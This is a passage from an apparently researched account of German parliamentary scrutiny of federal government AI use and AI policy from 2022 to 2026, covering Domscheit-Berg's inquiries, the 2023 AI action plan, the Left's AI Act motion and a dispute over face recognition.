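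This is a fair description of the technology, and no list could include every spam filter, but it is a weaker reason for not knowing more. In 2022 the signatories had suggested another boundary, asking whether the government counted every automated system that could affect basic rights, health or safety. That test depends on a system's effect on people rather than on whether it is "really" AI. The government answered only that it used the definition in its AI strategy.

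The government's other argument was secrecy. In 2024 it refused to answer for the three intelligence services, even in classified form. It said that outsiders who knew which data a service bought could falsify the data before the purchase, and that if they knew the manufacturer, they could try to infiltrate it. Naming outside evaluators could also make them targets for spies.

These are real risks, but the government applied the argument unevenly. In January 2022 it listed some of the BKA's systems and withheld two. In May 2023 it refused to describe any, warning that even naming the manufacturers could help suspects avoid surveillance. Four months later it published the makers and prices of several products, including Cognitec's, and did not explain the change. The signatories also asked in three rounds how often the government had briefed parliamentary committees on the security authorities'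 AI, a number that would not have revealed anyone's methods. Each time the government replied with the same sentence, that it reported continuously and as the occasion required.

### What the numbers can show

The number of reported government uses of AI rose from more than 80 in early 2022 to 119 in 2023. According to the Left's 2025 inquiry, the 2024 answer raised the total to over 200. The later papers date the 2023 round to January 2023 and the 2024 round to January 2024, but these dates are unreliable. In 2024 the signatories also cited two other 2023 papers, 20/9419 and 20/9685, as evidence that public bodies had long been using AI, but took no figures from them.

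The totals do not give a growth rate, because the questions changed and by 2024 expressly included generative AI. The police were partly included at first, then left out, then included again. The agencies also differed in what they counted as one use. The German Weather Service put all its forecasting and climate work into a single entry, while the Federal Institute of Hydrology divided its own into 11. Four research agencies, for materials, risk assessment, hydrology and geosciences, account for 46 of the 95 entries of May 2023. Some entries were only plans, and one numbered entry came from an agency that wrote that it currently used no AI.

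Nobody outside the government checked the entries, and some contradict each other. In January 2022 the government said certifiers tested airport baggage scanners with risk-based methods. In August it said they did not use such methods, and in May 2023 it again said they did.

Self-reported answers are more trustworthy where they are unflattering. An agency has an incentive to call its system low-risk or to describe routine checking as evaluation, but little reason to claim falsely that it has no risk assessment. The 50 entries with no risk model applied are therefore better evidence than the 52 with a reassuring label. Once planned systems are removed, the lists also give a minimum count of the uses that authorities recognise as AI. They do not show how many people a system affects or how often it is wrong. A register would not solve that by itself, because authorities would have to fill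 it in too, but it would give them a single definition of AI and keep the entries public between inquiries.

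## 2023 to 2026: the AI action plan, public-interest and open-source AI, and what followed

While Domscheit-Berg was asking the ministries what AI they already used, the research ministry was preparing a plan to get more AI built. Minister Bettina Stark-Watzinger of the FDP announced the AI action plan in August 2023 and presented it on 7 November, according to *Die deutsche Antwort auf ChatGPT* (2023), a press release from the parliamentary group of the SPD, one of the governing parties. The ministry presented the plan as its response to ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released to the public a year earlier.

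### What the research ministry promised

The Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) promised to invest more than 1.6 billion euros in AI during the parliamentary term. Its yearly AI spending had grown from 17.4 million euros in 2017 to 280.4 million in 2022, and it planned to spend 427.2 million in 2023 and 483.3 million in 2024. The figures for 2022 to 2024 total about 1.19 billion, so most of the remaining 400 million would have had to come in 2025, for which the ministry gave no figure.

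The money was for 50 measures already under way and at least 20 new ones. The BMBF wanted to fund research into more robust machine-learning models, new research groups led by women, and large models that scientists could use to study the climate, energy and the environment. The six AI research centres were to get 61 million euros a year.

For computing capacity, the ministry relied mainly on JUPITER, a supercomputer due to start up at the Jülich research centre in the last quarter of 2024. JUPITER is an "exascale" machine, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. Munich and Stuttgart were to get exascale machines later. Germany had the third-largest number of systems among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers but ranked only sixth in combined performance. The ministry also wanted to give start-ups and smaller companies easier access to public machines, so that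 they could test early models without renting capacity from American cloud companies.

The plan also mentions 150 additional AI professorships. Mario Brandenburg, the ministry's parliamentary state secretary, told the Bundestag's research committee that the government had raised the old target of 100. But the BMBF listed the 150 among the things it already had and wanted to build on. They partly address the doubts Joana Cotar raised in 2019 about whether German universities could fill the chairs. However, the total includes posts from a tenure-track programme for early-career academics, so it does not show that 150 established researchers had come from abroad.

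Brandenburg, an FDP member, had complained in 2019 that the government refused to give indicators of success for the AI strategy. The plan he now defended did set measurable targets. Germany was to publish more on AI than Britain, double its AI patents and match Japan and South Korea in AI patents. But the ministry set no dates for these targets and gave costs for hardly any individual measure. Domscheit-Berg's 2019 complaint about missing dates and costs would also fit much of this list, though she is not known to have applied it to the plan.

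### A plan without the other ministries

The BMBF acknowledged that its plan updated its own contribution to the existing AI strategy rather than setting out a new one, and it invited the other ministries to join in. It had received just over a third of the money set aside for the strategy, the largest share of any ministry, so most of the money was outside its control.

On the day Stark-Watzinger announced the plan, Bitkom (2023), the association of Germany's digital industry, welcomed it but complained that its place in the government's overall AI strategy was still open. Bitkom thought this was where action was most needed, because it thought Germany was bad at turning research into business.

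The research committee debated the plan on 29 November, and the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 61. Sitzung* (2023) gives the speeches in full. Marc Jongen of the AfD repeated the demand for a strategy covering all ministries. He added that AI funding in the finance, economy and digital ministries would fall sharply under the draft 2024 budget. Brandenburg said he could not comment on cuts in other ministries.

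Thomas Jarzombek of the CDU called the government's string of action plans a "simulation of government work" and quoted a press headline that described this one as a list of old projects. In 2019 Domscheit-Berg had accused a government led by his own party of failing to produce even the simulation of a strategy. Anna Christmann of the Greens told him that the same government had announced 5 billion euros for AI but spent only a little over 1 billion. Holger Mann of the SPD defended the plan by pointing to the growth in the ministry's budget. This is the best argument for the plan, because even if many of the projects were old, the ministry was spending far more on them than before.

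Domscheit-Berg did not sit on this committee, and no assessment of the action plan in her own name is known. She was a member of the digital committee, which met on 15 November, eight days after the launch. She spoke about AI several times that afternoon, but the plan was not on the agenda and she did not bring it up.

Petra Sitte spoke for the Left on 29 November, and her questions are the closest thing to a party verdict. She started from the ministry's observation that AI research was moving into private companies. The EU's AI Act was going to exempt systems built only for research, and Sitte feared that companies would use joint projects with universities to escape regulation. She also asked how other researchers could check results from AI that nobody could explain. Brandenburg replied that the ministry was putting a considerable part of its funding into explainable AI. He wanted to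 see the final act before taking a position on the exemption.

### Who pays for AI that serves the public?

In the action plan, the BMBF said that access to AI tools, skills and computing power, like fast internet, would one day belong to "Daseinsvorsorge", the basic services that the German state is expected to secure for everyone. This comes close to a case for public-interest AI, but the plan's measures mostly benefited scientists and companies. In a single line, the ministry promised to strengthen "AI-based social innovations", without specifying any funding.

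In February 2019 Domscheit-Berg had looked for a programme to fund young companies with a social purpose and found none. By 2023 the government had something similar in Civic Coding, an initiative of the labour, environment and family ministries to help civil society develop and use AI. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023) records that Domscheit-Berg asked about the initiative's results when a labour ministry official reported on it to the digital committee.

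Domscheit-Berg said that Civic Coding had funded its first 25 AI projects in March 2021. They included help for homeless people filling in forms, social benefits calculators, and translation into plain language. She thought these were good ideas, but she had read them "a thousand times" before. She wanted to know what had become of the projects and whether even one was now in real use.

Ana Dujić, who headed the labour ministry's digital think tank, said the aim was to help ideas grow at an early stage, because civil society had no other source of state funding for such projects. Domscheit-Berg said she supported that and only wanted to know whether anyone checked on the projects later. Dujić said yes. Domscheit-Berg asked where she could find the information, and the chair ended the debate for lack of time.

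Her question was fair, because many publicly funded software projects end at the prototype stage, and a benefits calculator is useless if no one maintains it after the grant runs out. She could not show that the 25 projects had ended this way, and the ministry gave no example of one that had lasted.

She was also unhappy with the think tank. Its website listed six main topics, but she counted 17 texts about AI, five about protecting employees' data and two about power and cooperation. The newest text on employees' data was three and a half years old. Dujić answered that her three teams were about the same size and that AI dominated because of the negotiations in Brussels. Dujić also said the labour and interior ministries were about to finish a draft law on employees' data, which suggests that the website did not accurately reflect the work being done.

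Domscheit-Berg's position on open-source AI is less clear. The BMBF complained in its plan that large American and Chinese companies developed most generative models and kept them closed, and it named open-source software as a possible German strength, especially in products for business customers. At the digital committee's November meeting, Tabea Rößner of the Greens expressed concern that a recent order by the American president would benefit proprietary systems. A government official replied that economy minister Robert Habeck saw benefits in open source but also thought openness could create security risks.

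Domscheit-Berg did not join this discussion, but asked the think tank why its only social media accounts were on X and YouTube and whether it would move to services such as Mastodon, which runs on open-source software. Her questions fit the support for open source that she had expressed in 2019, but she did not call on the state that day to publish publicly funded AI models under an open licence.

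### The motion on generative AI

The Left set out its fullest list of demands on AI in a motion dated 22 June 2023, which the Bundestag debated on 6 July. In *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren*, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) asked parliament to tell the government what to argue for in the final negotiations on the AI Act. Domscheit-Berg's name comes second, after Sitte's and before the alphabetical part of the list of signatories, which suggests that she was more involved than an ordinary co-signatory.

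The signatories wanted the government to treat foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, in the same way as high-risk AI. A public authority would have to check every high-risk system before it went on the market. They also called for these changes:

- a clear label on AI-generated content that goes beyond private use;
- a ban on biometric identification in public spaces and on systems that claim to recognise emotions;
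- a ban on AI that predicts crimes or assesses pupils of compulsory school age;
- a right to have a human review an automated decision and explain what would have led to a better outcome.

Another demand, based directly on Domscheit-Berg's inquiries, was that qualified staff assess every AI system in the federal government using one standard risk-class model. An independent body would then evaluate each system every year, and the public would be able to look up all of them in an AI register.

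Barbara Lenk of the AfD rejected the motion. In *Barbara Lenk, July 6, 2023, Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an English translation of her speech from the official minutes, she accused the Left of chasing "the phantom of an alleged discrimination by means of algorithms". She argued that boundless regulation would stifle start-ups and small and medium-sized businesses.

Lenk was wrong to call discrimination a phantom. When the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, proposed in November to take systems for job advertisements off the high-risk list, Domscheit-Berg told the digital committee that people had already found risks of discrimination in such systems in practice.

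Sitte and colleagues partly answered the point about small firms by arguing that the providers of generative AI had the greatest technical means to comply with strict rules. That is true of OpenAI or Google, but the motion applied to all foundation models, regardless of the developer's size, and had no exception for open-source projects. The signatories also wanted to end the exemption for research systems once the public could use them, so a university that released a model for everyone to try would have faced the same duties as a large company. This is hard to reconcile with the wish for more public-interest AI, because charities and universities have fewer lawyers than technology companies.

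The federal government took nearly the opposite view. Christmann, who also served as the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, told the digital committee that the AI Act should regulate mainly the uses of AI, and that developers of foundation models should only have to meet transparency rules. The EU eventually settled between the two positions, with separate rules for general-purpose models that are stricter for the most powerful ones and partly relaxed for open-source ones.

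### A dispute over face recognition

The Left's motion was on the digital committee's public agenda on 8 November 2023 (Bundestag, *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung*, 2023). A week later, Domscheit-Berg pressed the government on two of the motion's demands.

Domscheit-Berg began with biometric identification, which the government wanted to ban in real time but allow afterwards. She asked whether "afterwards" began a minute later, half an hour later or the next day. Malte Büttner of the justice ministry said that real time ended once the recording was complete. She objected that a recording was complete after one second. Büttner replied that searching a recording for one particular person was a different kind of state action from identifying everyone in front of a camera.

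In her second turn she described the case that worried her, in which cameras record every demonstration and market square, and a police officer checks the footage against a database of offenders the next day. The officer has a specific reason for the search, but the stored footage also shows everyone else who walked past. She expected this to lead to more cameras and to discourage people from moving about freely. More than 30 organisations had raised similar concerns in an open letter.

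Christmann had defended the government's distinction by saying that a later search needs a concrete reason. The police officer in Domscheit-Berg's example has a concrete reason, so that defence does not address her concern. Büttner admitted that the AI Act could not fully prevent such a case, since it does not regulate video surveillance. He said Germany would require a judge's approval for serious intrusions. This is a better safeguard, but it limits only searches, not how much footage the state keeps.

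The final act mostly follows the government's position. It bans police from using real-time identification in public spaces, with some exceptions, and allows later searches under conditions that usually include approval from a judge or another authority.

Domscheit-Berg also asked whether the government still opposed having outside bodies check high-risk systems before they reached the market. Christmann said it did, and called this the basic principle of the act.

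### After she left parliament

Sonja Lemke, a new member for the Left, took over the series of inquiries in 2025. She and her colleagues reused much of Domscheit-Berg's argument and added questions of their own. They asked whether ministries had compared a system's cost with its purpose, whether they had considered alternatives with less risk of discrimination, and whether another authority already had a system they could reuse.

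The new government of CDU, CSU and SPD had given them more reason to ask. In their coalition agreement, the parties promised an administrative revolution using AI and planned to use it in tax offices, courts and family services. They also planned to let security authorities analyse data automatically for certain purposes. Two draft laws would allow the Federal Police and the Federal Criminal Police Office to use AI in investigations and to train such systems on real data.

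The supervision of AI lagged behind these plans. Under the AI Act, Germany should have published contact details for its responsible authorities by 2 August 2025. Lemke and her co-signatories pointed out that the government had not even agreed on a draft law naming those authorities, and that the draft budget for 2026 had no money for them. Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and their colleagues had asked for a properly funded authority more than two years earlier.

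The new digital ministry answered for the federal government on 21 November 2025. It again refused to discuss the intelligence services, and this time also refused to discuss police and investigating authorities and everything under the defence ministry, apart from details in individual answers. It argued that opponents could use information about the armed forces to work out how ready the forces were to fight. In 2023 the government had still published a list of 24 police uses of AI.

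The Left returned to the subject with a motion of 17 March 2026, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* ("Taking the social risks of AI applications seriously"; Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026). Of the twelve members named on the 2023 motion, only Clara Bünger, Nicole Gohlke and Sören Pellmann signed this one. Domscheit-Berg had been out of parliament for a year and is not known to have commented on the motion or on Lemke's inquiry.
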